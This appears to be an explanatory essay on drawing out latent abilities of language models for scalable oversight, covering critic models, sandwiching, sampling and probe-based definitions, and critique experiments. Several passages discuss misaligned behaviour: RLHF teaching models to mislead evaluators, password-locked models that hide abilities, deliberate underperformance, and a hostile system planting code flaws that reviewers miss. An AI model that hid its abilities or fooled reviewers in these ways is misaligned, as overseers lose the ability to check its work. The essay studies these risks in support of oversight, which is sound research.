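# Eliciting latent capabilities in language models for scalable oversight, and the dual-use risk

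## Why overseers want to draw more out of language models

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably on work that people cannot easily judge alone. Most methods use one AI system to help a person check the work of another. They rely on abilities that a language model may have but not show when someone just asks it a question, such as spotting an error in a long program or a consequence that a reader would overlook. Researchers call bringing out such abilities elicitation. It appeals to overseers because a model they already have may be able to review work better than it currently does. Elicitation also carries a dual-use risk, because the skill of finding faults is just as useful to people who want to exploit them.

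*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with the characters "/safedir". The path of a neighbouring folder called /safedir-old begins with the same characters, so the program would let its files through, a flaw that is easy to miss on a quick reading. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to write critiques, which are written statements of specific flaws in an answer. Given the question and the program, CriticGPT pointed out this flaw and another involving links that redirect from one folder to another.

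A busy reviewer could easily approve that program. OpenAI's critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Finding bugs didn't require a larger model, since CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of training) as the ChatGPT models in the study. Plain ChatGPT, when simply asked for a critique, caught many more of the bugs that contractors had planted than human reviewers did.

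By the end of 2025, OpenAI routinely used the same underlying model to write code and to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. An edit does not prove that the comment was right, and the reviewer had dedicated training. Still, the model could often identify faults in its own code when assigned to review it.

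Cases like these raise three questions. The first is whether the model already had the ability to name the fault before anyone drew it out. This is uncertain for CriticGPT, which had extra training on critiques, but prompted ChatGPT had no such training. The second is whether drawing out an ability creates anything new. If training supplied knowledge or skill that the model lacked, that is teaching, and it made the model more capable. The third is who else could use the ability. A critique that explains how to get past the /safedir check helps the program's owner fix the check, but it would also help an intruder bypass it. An AI system with goals contrary to its developers' could use the same skill to judge which faults a reviewer is likely to miss.

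### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through it and adjust the numbers so that it gives the actual next fragment, or token, a higher probability. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The resulting base model has learned only to continue text. After a medical question it may produce a sound answer, a forum argument or more questions, because all of these follow medical questions on the internet.

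Supervised fine-tuning narrows this range by training the model to imitate examples of the answers developers want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses human judgements instead of examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps: people evaluate the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their evaluations, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to raise its predicted scores.

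Drawing out a model's abilities can take surprisingly little human feedback. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's research strategy, reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes. This training raised human preference scores as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. That suggests most of the ability was already in the base model, but preference scores are limited evidence of ability because raters may like tone and layout as much as substance.

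Improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name. For programming, developers often use automatic tests instead of human raters. It is harder to say whether such training uncovers abilities or builds them than it was for InstructGPT.

Changing the prompt, the text a model receives, can change the output a great deal without changing the model's numbers. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model from one company review programs written by another company's model. The reviewer flagged 10 of 56 faulty programs with the original prompt, and 25 when the prompt included an extra sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, although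 the sample was too small to rule out chance. The extra sentence may have made the reviewer better at finding faults, or it may partly have made the reviewer more willing to object. Dong labels the result exploratory.

Prompting takes the fewest resources of several ways to get more from a trained model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI estimates that the gain could equal that from five to twenty times more training compute. The institute is concerned with risk, because an evaluator who skips these steps will underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

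### Where human feedback gives out

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues formalize this with three quantities. R* is what developers want, such as a program being correct. R-human is the rating a person gives in limited time. R-train is the automatic score that replaces the person's rating during training. Training increases R-train, which is harmless while all three rise together. But if a model can raise R-train by looking correct without being correct, training rewards it for doing so.

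Wen and colleagues tested whether models become misleading when no one is trying to make them so. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the outputs within three to ten minutes. After RLHF, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the new programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read.

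The researchers scored programs only on whether they passed the two easiest tests, a narrow target that any optimiser would exploit, so one might object that they invited this result. But they chose this score because evaluators in a pilot study worked in much the same way, writing two or three simple tests per program. On the story questions, they also used a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbot answers, and with it people accepted wrong answers 46.7% of the time before RLHF and 70.2% after. The models were old and had only about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time, so these numbers should not be applied to current systems, although the mechanism does not depend on them.

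In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on OpenAI's early work in this area, Leike (2023) describes a long-run problem in which AI can do increasingly difficult tasks, but people's ability to evaluate them reliably does not keep up. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the tasks AI can do become too difficult for people to evaluate reliably. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep supervision working beyond that point.

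### The hope that checking is easier than finding

Leike's proposal is to have a model point out possible bugs and leave the person to confirm them. Behind it stands a general claim, that evaluation is easier than generation. The argument for assisted evaluation runs as follows:

1. A model can state specific flaws in a piece of work.
2. A person can check a stated flaw with much less effort than it would take to find it.
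3. So a person with such a model can judge work that the same person could not judge alone.

Premise 2 has a logical basis. One input on which a program misbehaves is enough to show that it has a bug, and anyone can run that input, whereas showing that the program has no bugs requires accounting for every possible input. A critique therefore reduces part of the question of whether the program has any bugs to the question of whether a particular flaw is real. Critiques don't help with flaws that no one points out, so the conclusion holds only as far as premise 1 does, and Leike concedes that such an assistant might not find every problem.

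A false critique also costs something. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of showing a comment to a programmer as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is a cost and each P a probability. If checking a comment takes an hour, or if most comments are wrong, the assistant does harm even when some of what it finds is real. OpenAI therefore tuned its reviewer to say less and be right more often.

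Everyday examples support the general claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* adds sport, smartphones and academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. That figure makes reviewers look a little more reliable than they are, because committees reject most papers and so two of them would often agree by chance.

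The essay also appeals to computer science, where most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve quickly even though their solutions are quick to check. But NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture is not evidence of how common such problems are in the work that overseers care about.

Models provide some direct evidence. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked each step of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems. Each model's judgments matched those of human annotators more often than its steps were correct. A checker that marked every step correct would match the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the models must have caught more real errors than they raised false alarms, though not necessarily most of the errors. Trębacz and colleagues found that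 their reviewer recovered a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. An earlier reviewer had found those bugs and people had confirmed them, so the result excludes any that both had missed.

The claim is false for some tasks. Anyone can write their own signature, but it takes an expert to tell a real one from a forgery. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key nobody can tell that the encrypted data is a picture of a dog. In other cases the advantage disappears. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) classes arithmetic and word problems as tasks where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it.

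Two kinds of failure matter more for oversight. The first arises when nobody has settled what counts as correct. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that, contrary to the old intuition, checking a complex program is now harder than producing one with coding agents, because a person's intent is never fully written down. Dong's results fit this. The first three families of reviewers never flagged 57 of the faulty programs, and two model raters judged that 44 of these broke requirements the task description had left open. A critic can raise such an issue, but only the person who asked for the program can say whether it is a flaw.

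Work is also harder to check when its author wants to hide a flaw. A malicious system could plant a weakness in training code by controlling only the random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. If the code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer also can't use the easiest test, which is to run it. Even according to the essay defending the principle that checking work is easier than producing it, rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

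### Cotra's proposal and the idea of sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known formulation of the problem of drawing out what a model can do when its supervisors know less than it does. She proposed that researchers practise on "narrowly superhuman" models, which have the potential to outdo some group of people at a particular task. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on more writing about symptoms and remedies than any internet forum user had read, yet when someone described an illness to it, it tended to continue the text as a random forum user might. The problem was how people could get the best advice it was capable of giving, and how they would know that they had it.

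Cotra was interested in tasks that have no clear score. A program can learn Go from whether it wins, even if its trainers don't understand its moves, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for good medical advice.

Language models have advanced well beyond GPT-3, and by late 2026 they write, run and review whole programs as agents. The difficulty Cotra described is now common, and a supervisor may struggle to check work that a model produces easily.

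Her suggested experiment is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the three parties. The experts can do the task and judge it. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The non-experts want the task done well but lack the knowledge to do it or to check it. They try to get reliable work out of the model by prompting, training or any other means, without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. In the medical case, that rules out consulting the literature. The experts grade the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. The researchers then revise the method and repeat, until non-experts can get the task right on the first attempt without an expert to correct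 them.

The design bans expert help because it is meant to teach us how to supervise a system when no library of expert answers exists. Training GPT-3 on doctors' answers might well produce good advice, but it would teach us nothing about that problem.

Some readers doubted that the proposal would turn up anything new. Business owners already rely on lawyers to draft their contracts, and centuries of practice have not made owners good judges of those contracts. Cotra replied that trying could itself produce the missing ideas. She also responded to the worry that demonstrating hidden abilities would speed up risky development. Leike points out that sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts can grade the results. As models improve, there are fewer tasks that any expert can reliably grade.

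## What it means for an ability to be latent

Sandwiching works only if the model already has most of the knowledge the task needs. Bad medical advice from GPT-3 doesn't show whether it has that knowledge, because a model that fails to use its knowledge can give the same answer as a model that has none. A summary posted under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes such models as having more knowledge or "latent capability" than their overseers or users. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show when simply asked, and that a small intervention can bring out. Researchers have tried to make "has" and "small" precise in three ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

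### Intervention, sampling and internal state

Bowman and colleagues call a system capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention can make it perform well. Their examples are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (putting a few worked examples in the prompt) with a moderate amount of good data. The intuition is that so little help could not supply a whole skill, so the model must already have had most of it. They call a capable system misaligned if it does badly when simply asked to do the task, without implying hostile intent. GPT-3 was misaligned in this sense when it answered a medical question in the voice of a random forum user.

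This definition fits what developers do, but "small-to-moderate" has no scale. With enough examples, fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill instead of drawing out one it already has. One attempt to supply a scale is excess description length, which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model takes in from training data.

Under a definition based on sampling, a model is capable of a task if at least one of k tries gives a correct answer. The answers can differ between tries because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. This test is easy to run when a program can check the answers, and because it involves no training, the model can't learn the skill from it.

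The third definition looks for the answer in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this idea an exact form for simple facts. They start with a question and a list of candidate answers, some correct and some not, and a method that scores each answer. The model's knowledge, relative to that scoring method, is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

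K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

If K = 1, every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The researchers compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. When the probe's scores give a clearly higher K, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

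One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58, and the language model Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 tries, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses".

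The researchers ran about 1,700 such questions on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The model has this knowledge under the internal-state definition, but not under the sampling definition with a limit of 1,000 tries.

One objection is that the probe could have learned the facts during its own training. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the people, companies and works in the training questions out of the test questions. They also kept the probe simple. A more powerful probe would be harder to trust, because when a model reads "37 × 84", its activations carry information about both numbers, and a large enough network trained on them could learn to multiply and find a product that the model never computed. When the model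 failed to produce the right answer, the researchers added it to the list themselves. Their result therefore shows that a probe can use the model's activations to tell a right answer from wrong ones, but not that the model can produce the right answer.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data. At one stage of training, the model failed this request but drew small blue circles when the researchers altered its internal representations directly. It had learned to change size and colour separately before ordinary prompting could elicit that ability. These were toy models drawing images 32 pixels wide, and the researchers offer the extension to other generative models as a hypothesis.

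### How many tries, and who picks the answer

Let p be the chance that a single try is correct. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.2% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and an 86% chance in 1,000. Evaluators would therefore report that the model cannot do the task if they allowed one try, but that it usually can if they allowed 1,000.

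Averages over many problems can also mislead. Suppose p is 0.004 for half the problems in a test and zero for the rest. The average on one try is still 0.2%, but with 1,000 tries the model solves only about 49% of the problems, because more tries don't help where p is zero.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets thresholds for what a model can do. A task counts as feasible only if the model's chance of success, p, exceeds a fixed margin, so that the model can solve it reliably within a finite budget and "lucky guesses" don't count. The paper treats success as effectively impossible if the model fails every one of many tries, such as 128. If p were 3/128, or about 2.3%, 128 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time, so p is probably smaller than that.

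However, a success rate below 2.3% can still be above zero. A model with p = 0.002 would fail all 128 tries 77% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000.

It is tempting to conclude that evaluators should keep raising k until they find whatever is there. But without a limit, the sampling definition breaks down:

1. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero.
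2. For any task with a written answer, at least one string is a correct answer.
3. If p is above zero, pass@k gets as close to 1 as one likes when k is large enough.
4. So every language model is capable of every task with a written answer.

Some sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens, which makes premise 1 false for those settings, but the definition shouldn't depend on them. The conclusion is absurd because it also applies to a model that has learned nothing. A program that picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁹⁴ of writing a given 20-token answer. Because that chance is above zero, with unlimited tries the program would count as having a latent ability to cure diseases and prove theorems.

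Fixing k removes the absurdity but leaves a second problem, because someone or something must still pick out the correct try. A model that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of opening a lock with 10,000 combinations in 10,000 tries, even though only the lock contains information about which guess is right.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how much the choice of picker matters. Their models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step. Drawing 1,000 answers per question and using the probe to choose among them raised this to 23.7%. A perfect picker, which chose a correct answer whenever one had been drawn, would have reached 44.3%. The researchers suggest that some of these extra correct answers were guesses, in which case the perfect picker supplied knowledge that the models lacked.

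A comment under Cotra's post mentions a writer on Reddit who got GPT-3 to guess the solution to a mystery story that none of the human readers had solved. The writer knew the solution and could recognise it when it appeared. The result is impressive if GPT-3 needed three guesses, but if it needed 3,000, it may have reached the solution by chance, as in the lock example.

In oversight, the picker is often a person who cannot judge the answers unaided. If a reviewer model writes 1,000 critiques of a program and two are correct, it is close to useless to that person, because they would have to check them all. The same model could be very useful to someone with an automatic test for whether an attack on the program works. Only the user with the test can access the ability, even though p is the same for both.

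A claim that an ability is latent is incomplete without a description of who or what picks an answer from the model's tries, and without limits on the number of tries, any training, and the effort spent looking for a prompt. If "latent" is defined by what a probe can detect in the model's internal state, the definition also needs a limit on how powerful the probe may be.

### Knowledge, propensity and borrowed ability

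Knowledge is often part of an ability but rarely all of it. In the comments, Abram Demski suggested describing Cotra's programme as finding models with inaccessible information and getting them to reveal it. Cotra replied that this fits advice but is an awkward way to describe writing stories or solving programming puzzles. A model may have read every rule of a programming language and still be unable to trace what a long program does. An overseer therefore cannot infer from evidence of hidden knowledge, such as the probe's results, that a model has a hidden skill at reviewing.

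Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A participant in *How do you try to discourage all "deliberate mistakes"?*, an online discussion of GPT-3, points out that GPT-3 continues a misspelled prompt with more spelling mistakes, although it can spell. The participant calls this "hiding its intelligence" in a small way. Another objects that GPT-3 was built to predict text, and a misspelled word is the right prediction after misspelled text.

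Both accept that the output understates the ability, but they disagree over whether to call this hiding. The distinction matters little for measurement, since either way a tester who used only badly spelled prompts would conclude that GPT-3 could not spell. It matters more for deciding what to do next, because an overseer can correct a tendency to match the prompt by writing a better prompt, but that may not work on a model that underperforms on purpose.

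Park and colleagues connect latent abilities to an older distinction in cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who always speaks one language at home is competent in the other without showing it. They also cite language models that performed poorly on several tasks in BigBench, a large collection of tests, until researchers prompted them to reason step by step, which produced large gains.

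A third distinction is between what a model can do and what a larger system containing it can do. If a model passes a multiplication to a calculator, it has shown that it can recognise when to multiply and which numbers to use, but the calculator has done the arithmetic. Giving a model a command line is a standard form of elicitation, and evaluators who want to know what a user could achieve are right to include it, but any success should then be credited to the model and its tools together. One way to check whether the tools account for the success is to see whether a much weaker model does equally well with them.

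People can be part of such a combination. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants questioned a chat model about difficult exam questions and did better than either they or the model did alone. That is good news for oversight, but the result measures what the pair could do. Some of the gain came from participants noticing inconsistent answers and applying their own judgement, so not all of it should be credited to the model.

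### Does anything inside the model mark the truth?

Even with a fixed budget, how well elicitation works depends on how a model represents its training text. The internet's medical writing contains sound advice, outdated advice and nonsense, and GPT-3 learned to continue all three. Demski described two extremes. At one, GPT-3 forms a good picture of the truth and then adds noise to imitate a particular writer. For instance, it might represent a forum user as diabetic while writing the confused posts of someone unaware of their condition. At the other, GPT-3 has many possible statements about medicine and no way to tell the good ones from the rest. Demski thought the reality lay somewhere in between, but did not know where.

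If the truth-with-noise view is right, elicitation should take little effort and should generalize, because the model already separates true from false. Overseers could train it to report what is true on questions they can check and expect it to keep doing so on questions they can't. If the other view is right, prompting can change whose voice the model imitates but can't make it select what is true. Overseers would need what Demski calls an external truth filter, such as answers labelled by doctors, and the model would do well only in the areas the filter covered. Demski concluded that Cotra's project would then be basically doomed.

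Another commenter, magfrump, doubted that GPT-3 had any general division between truth and noise but still expected it to contain some hidden expertise. For example, thousands of people describe the side effects of their medicines online. If the severity of a side effect depends on about 15 facts about a person, a model could pick up the pattern by learning to predict such posts, and might learn something that medical science has not worked out. On this view, a model has many separate narrow skills, and drawing out one of them gives little evidence about the others.

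Demski replied that hidden skill in medicine should lead us to expect hidden skill in many other fields, unless there is some special reason to single out medicine. The two also disagreed about combining skills. Demski expected a model that was good at diagnosis and at dietary advice to be at least reasonable at dietary advice for a particular illness, but magfrump thought combining knowledge from different fields was much harder than being very good in each. Demski answered that learning one task often helps with another, and magfrump then conceded part of the point. Current models, which combine many skills in a single programming project, look more like what Demski expected. However, they have had far more training than GPT-3, so they are weak evidence of which hidden skills GPT-3 had.

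Demski also proposed an experiment that was essentially RLHF, with people judging when GPT-3's writing was intelligent and helpful. Demski expected it to bring out at least some implicit knowledge. People do prefer the answers of models trained with RLHF, but this doesn't show which of the two views is right, because people may also find those models' wrong answers more convincing.

The probe results are more direct evidence on this question. Gekhman and colleagues' probe was trained on one set of people and companies, and it ranked answers about others better than the model's own output probabilities did. This would be hard to explain if the activations didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It supports the truth-with-noise view for simple facts, though how strongly varied widely by model. The probe's K exceeded the best outside score by 57% for Gemma but by only 14% for Llama,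 another of the three models.

However, the probe may be detecting what a well-informed writer would say rather than what is correct. Both signals would rank the makers of a bus in the same order. They would differ on questions that well-informed writers get wrong, which are the questions where overseers would most want help. Researchers can't separate the two signals using questions with known answers unless they deliberately include some that most experts answer wrongly.

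### Three hard cases

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in a million tries. Its chance of at least one correct answer (pass@k) is about 0.1% in 1,000 tries and 63% in a million. Whether this is a latent ability depends partly on how often random guessing would succeed. Guessing does as well when the answer is a six-digit number, so the result would be no evidence of ability. But a one-in-a-million success rate is vastly better than chance when the answer is a proof several hundred tokens long, so the model must have considerable relevant skill.

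A skill that appears only rarely across many tries may still be out of reach if a person has to check each one. A program that checks proofs automatically may get through a million tries, but a person spending one minute on each would need about eight working years. The discussion of deliberate mistakes raises a similar worry about a model that occasionally writes a good research paper. If most of its papers are awful or mediocre, one participant suggests, it may just be a "monkey at a typewriter". The participant also suggests pre-registration, fixing in advance how many papers to generate and how to judge them, so that nobody can search the output afterwards for a success.

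Researchers can train a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a certain string. Without the string, the model may never succeed even in a very large number of samples, but with it, the model succeeds on the first try. Adding one word to a prompt is about as small as an intervention can be, so the model is capable by Bowman and colleagues' definition.

But the intervention is small only for someone who knows the password. An evaluator who had to guess it would have about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters to try. The budget therefore has to include the effort of finding a prompt as well as using it. An ability can be readily available to the person who set the password but, in practice, absent for the person responsible for checking the model. Other interventions, such as fine-tuning, may elicit the ability without the password.

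The hardest case is a prompt that contains the method. Three prompts could each ask a model to review the /safedir program that CriticGPT criticised. The first asks it to look for security flaws. The second explains that comparing the first characters of two paths can confuse neighbouring folders, and asks whether this matters here. The third states that the program will let through files from /safedir-old and asks for a critique. A good critique in response to the first prompt is evidence that the model can find the flaw. After the second, the model has at most applied a method to a case, and after the third it has only written up a finding that someone else made.

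The intervention definition alone does not separate these prompts, because all of them are short and none changes the model's weights. Length is a poor guide to how much information a prompt provides. A general instruction to reason step by step contains no information about any particular problem, so an improvement after it is good evidence of a latent ability. But if a prompt contains the grammar of a language the model has never seen, and the model can then translate that language, this shows that the model can learn from a grammar, but the prompt taught it the language, even though no training took place.

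*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures the difference. It breaks a task into steps and records how often the model gets a step right under three conditions. Natural capability is the success rate when the prompt includes none of the earlier results the step depends on. Intrinsic capability is the rate when the prompt includes the correct results, and resilience capability is the rate when it includes false ones. A model with low natural and high intrinsic capability can do the step itself but is not getting the earlier results right.

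The same comparison would work for a code reviewer. An evaluator could run the reviewer with no hint, with a correct hint about where the flaw is, and with a hint that points to a harmless line. If the reviewer does well only with the correct hint, the evaluator has found the flaw for it. If it also reports a flaw in the harmless line, it may have just been agreeing with the prompt when it succeeded with the correct hint.

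## Finding errors: what models notice and what they say

Overseers need models that find flaws without hints and explain them well enough for a person to check. In OpenAI's founding experiment on this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, since the passage ends by naming the king as Minecraft Steve.

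A single model learned from human examples to write summaries, judge whether a summary contained flaws, write critiques, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. If separate models had written and reviewed the summaries, the writer might have had knowledge that the reviewer lacked. The researchers expected that a jointly trained model able to recognise a mistake in one role could also do so in the others.

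### How much the critiques helped people

In the main test, labelers, who were hourly contractors, wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's own ratings of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a labeler doing the task honestly, and from the same labeler trying to include a flaw that readers would struggle to spot.

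Labelers with help found about 50% more critiques and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the extra critiques were about minor points, often omissions, but the number of major and critical ones also rose.

A higher count could mean only that labelers adopted whatever the model suggested. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 critiques per answer without help, 1.06 when they saw four suggestions and 1.31 when they saw eight. The planted flaws help test this, because the person who planted each flaw knows what it is. Labelers found 45% of these flaws with help and 27% without. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. With help, valid critiques per answer rose from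 0.62 to 0.96, while the share that were valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%. Invalid critiques must therefore also have risen, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

The task was also fairly easy. It took labelers up to about ten minutes, and they were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model reading parts that the labelers skipped. That help is useful, but it doesn't show that critiques help people judge work they couldn't have judged with more time.

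Saunders and colleagues also prompted a model trained in the style of InstructGPT that had not been trained to write critiques, and found its critiques "surprisingly helpful". The model trained on critiques wrote better ones, and people wrote the best. So by 2022 a prompt could already bring out some ability to criticise in a general assistant. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

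### Scoring an answer and naming its flaw

To write a good critique, a model has to detect that something is wrong and then put it into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how much gets lost between detecting and stating. They compared three uses of the same model. A generator writes answers, a discriminator scores whether an answer is flawed without saying why, and a critic states a flaw. A score and a sentence are hard to compare directly, so the researchers gave all three the same job of choosing between two answers:

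1. The model writes two answers to one question.
2. The generator's result, G, is the average quality of its answers, which is what choosing by coin toss would give.
3. For the discriminator's result, D, the model scores both answers and the researchers keep the one it scores as less likely to be flawed.
4. For the critic's result, C, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious valid critique.

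The discriminator-critique gap is D − C. When it is positive, the model's scores lead to better choices than its critiques do. D − G measures whether the model can recognise its own poor answers, and C − G measures how much its critiques would help someone choose between its answers.

The method limits how large all these differences can be. When a judge compares the chosen answer with one drawn at random from the same pair, they are the same answer half the time, which counts as half a win. Even a perfect chooser therefore wins only 75% of comparisons, against 50% for a coin toss. But using two answers to the same question has an advantage, because a discriminator can't do well just by recognising hard questions, which tend to get flawed answers. It could do so if it had to sort answers to many questions.

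The researchers ran the comparison on summaries and on four artificial tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to state | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw, in words | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list | A condition that the values break | Positive |
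| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Negative |

Both scores and critiques did better than random choice, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, the discriminator-critique gap stayed about the same from the weakest of five models to the strongest. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on RACE. The researchers found no clear sign that critiques caught up with scores as models grew, and took this to imply that larger models still have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques.

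### Does a good score mean the model has found the flaw?

The step from scores to hidden knowledge rests on this argument:

1. The model's scores separate flawed answers from sound ones better than its critiques do.
2. Scores can do this only if the model has detected the flaws.
3. So the model has detected flaws that it doesn't state.

Premise 2 is doubtful, because a discriminator might rank answers fairly well without finding any flaws, by relying on features that tend to accompany them. Saunders and colleagues note that their own discriminator might have recognised labelers' writing styles and marked down the labelers whose answers were usually poor. Newer model judges may have the same problem. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google guidance that such judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and react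 differently when the options are reordered.

Another of the 2022 tests counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. The same labeler had written both, so recognising the writer would not have helped. The discriminator's score did better than a method that generated many critiques and used the model's helpfulness rating of the best one. Generating more critiques helped, but the results seemed to level off below the discriminator's. This is some evidence that the model detected more than it could state, though it isn't conclusive, because misleading summaries may have a style of their own and the helpfulness rating may have favoured safe, minor objections over severe ones.

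The positive gap on 3-SAT can't come from a labeler's style, since a program generated the puzzles and a model answered them. But a discriminator could do well there without locating the broken condition. If most of the conditions that mention a value f require it to be false, an answer that makes f true is more likely to break one of them. A model that gave such answers lower scores for this reason would often be right, but it would have no particular condition to name.

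The negative gaps can mislead in the opposite direction, because the critic gets help that the discriminator doesn't. Suppose one answer is right, the other is wrong, and the model has to criticise both. The checker will reject any critique of the right answer. Let c be the chance that the critique of the wrong answer is valid. When it is valid, the method picks the right answer, and otherwise it has to guess, so its success rate is

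c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

Suppose the wrong answer covers two RACE questions with four options each, and gets one of them wrong. A critic that chose a question at random, and then one of the three other options, would produce a valid critique one time in six. It would therefore pick the right answer 58% of the time, while a discriminator that guessed at random would do so 50% of the time. The gap would be negative even though neither used any information from the passage.

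Saunders and colleagues suspect that extra tries of this kind produced their negative gaps. They also suggest that writing a critique may work like step-by-step reasoning, and so reveal flaws that a score alone misses. The extra tries help with oversight, because a person will check the critiques. They are a problem only for inferring what the model knows.

A more direct test would introduce only one flaw into a sound answer, for example by altering a figure, and check whether the score drops. If it does, the score depends on the flaw, and it is reasonable to look for a prompt or training that gets the model to name it, although some flaws may be hard to put into words. If the score depends only on length or style, there is no hidden critique to elicit.

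A critic can also outperform a discriminator because of how people label the training data. If nobody has discovered some type of security weakness, labelers will mark programs that have it as secure, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to approve them. A critic learns to write criticisms that people will confirm, so it may point out the weakness if programmers could recognise it from a description.

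### Catches and false alarms in code review

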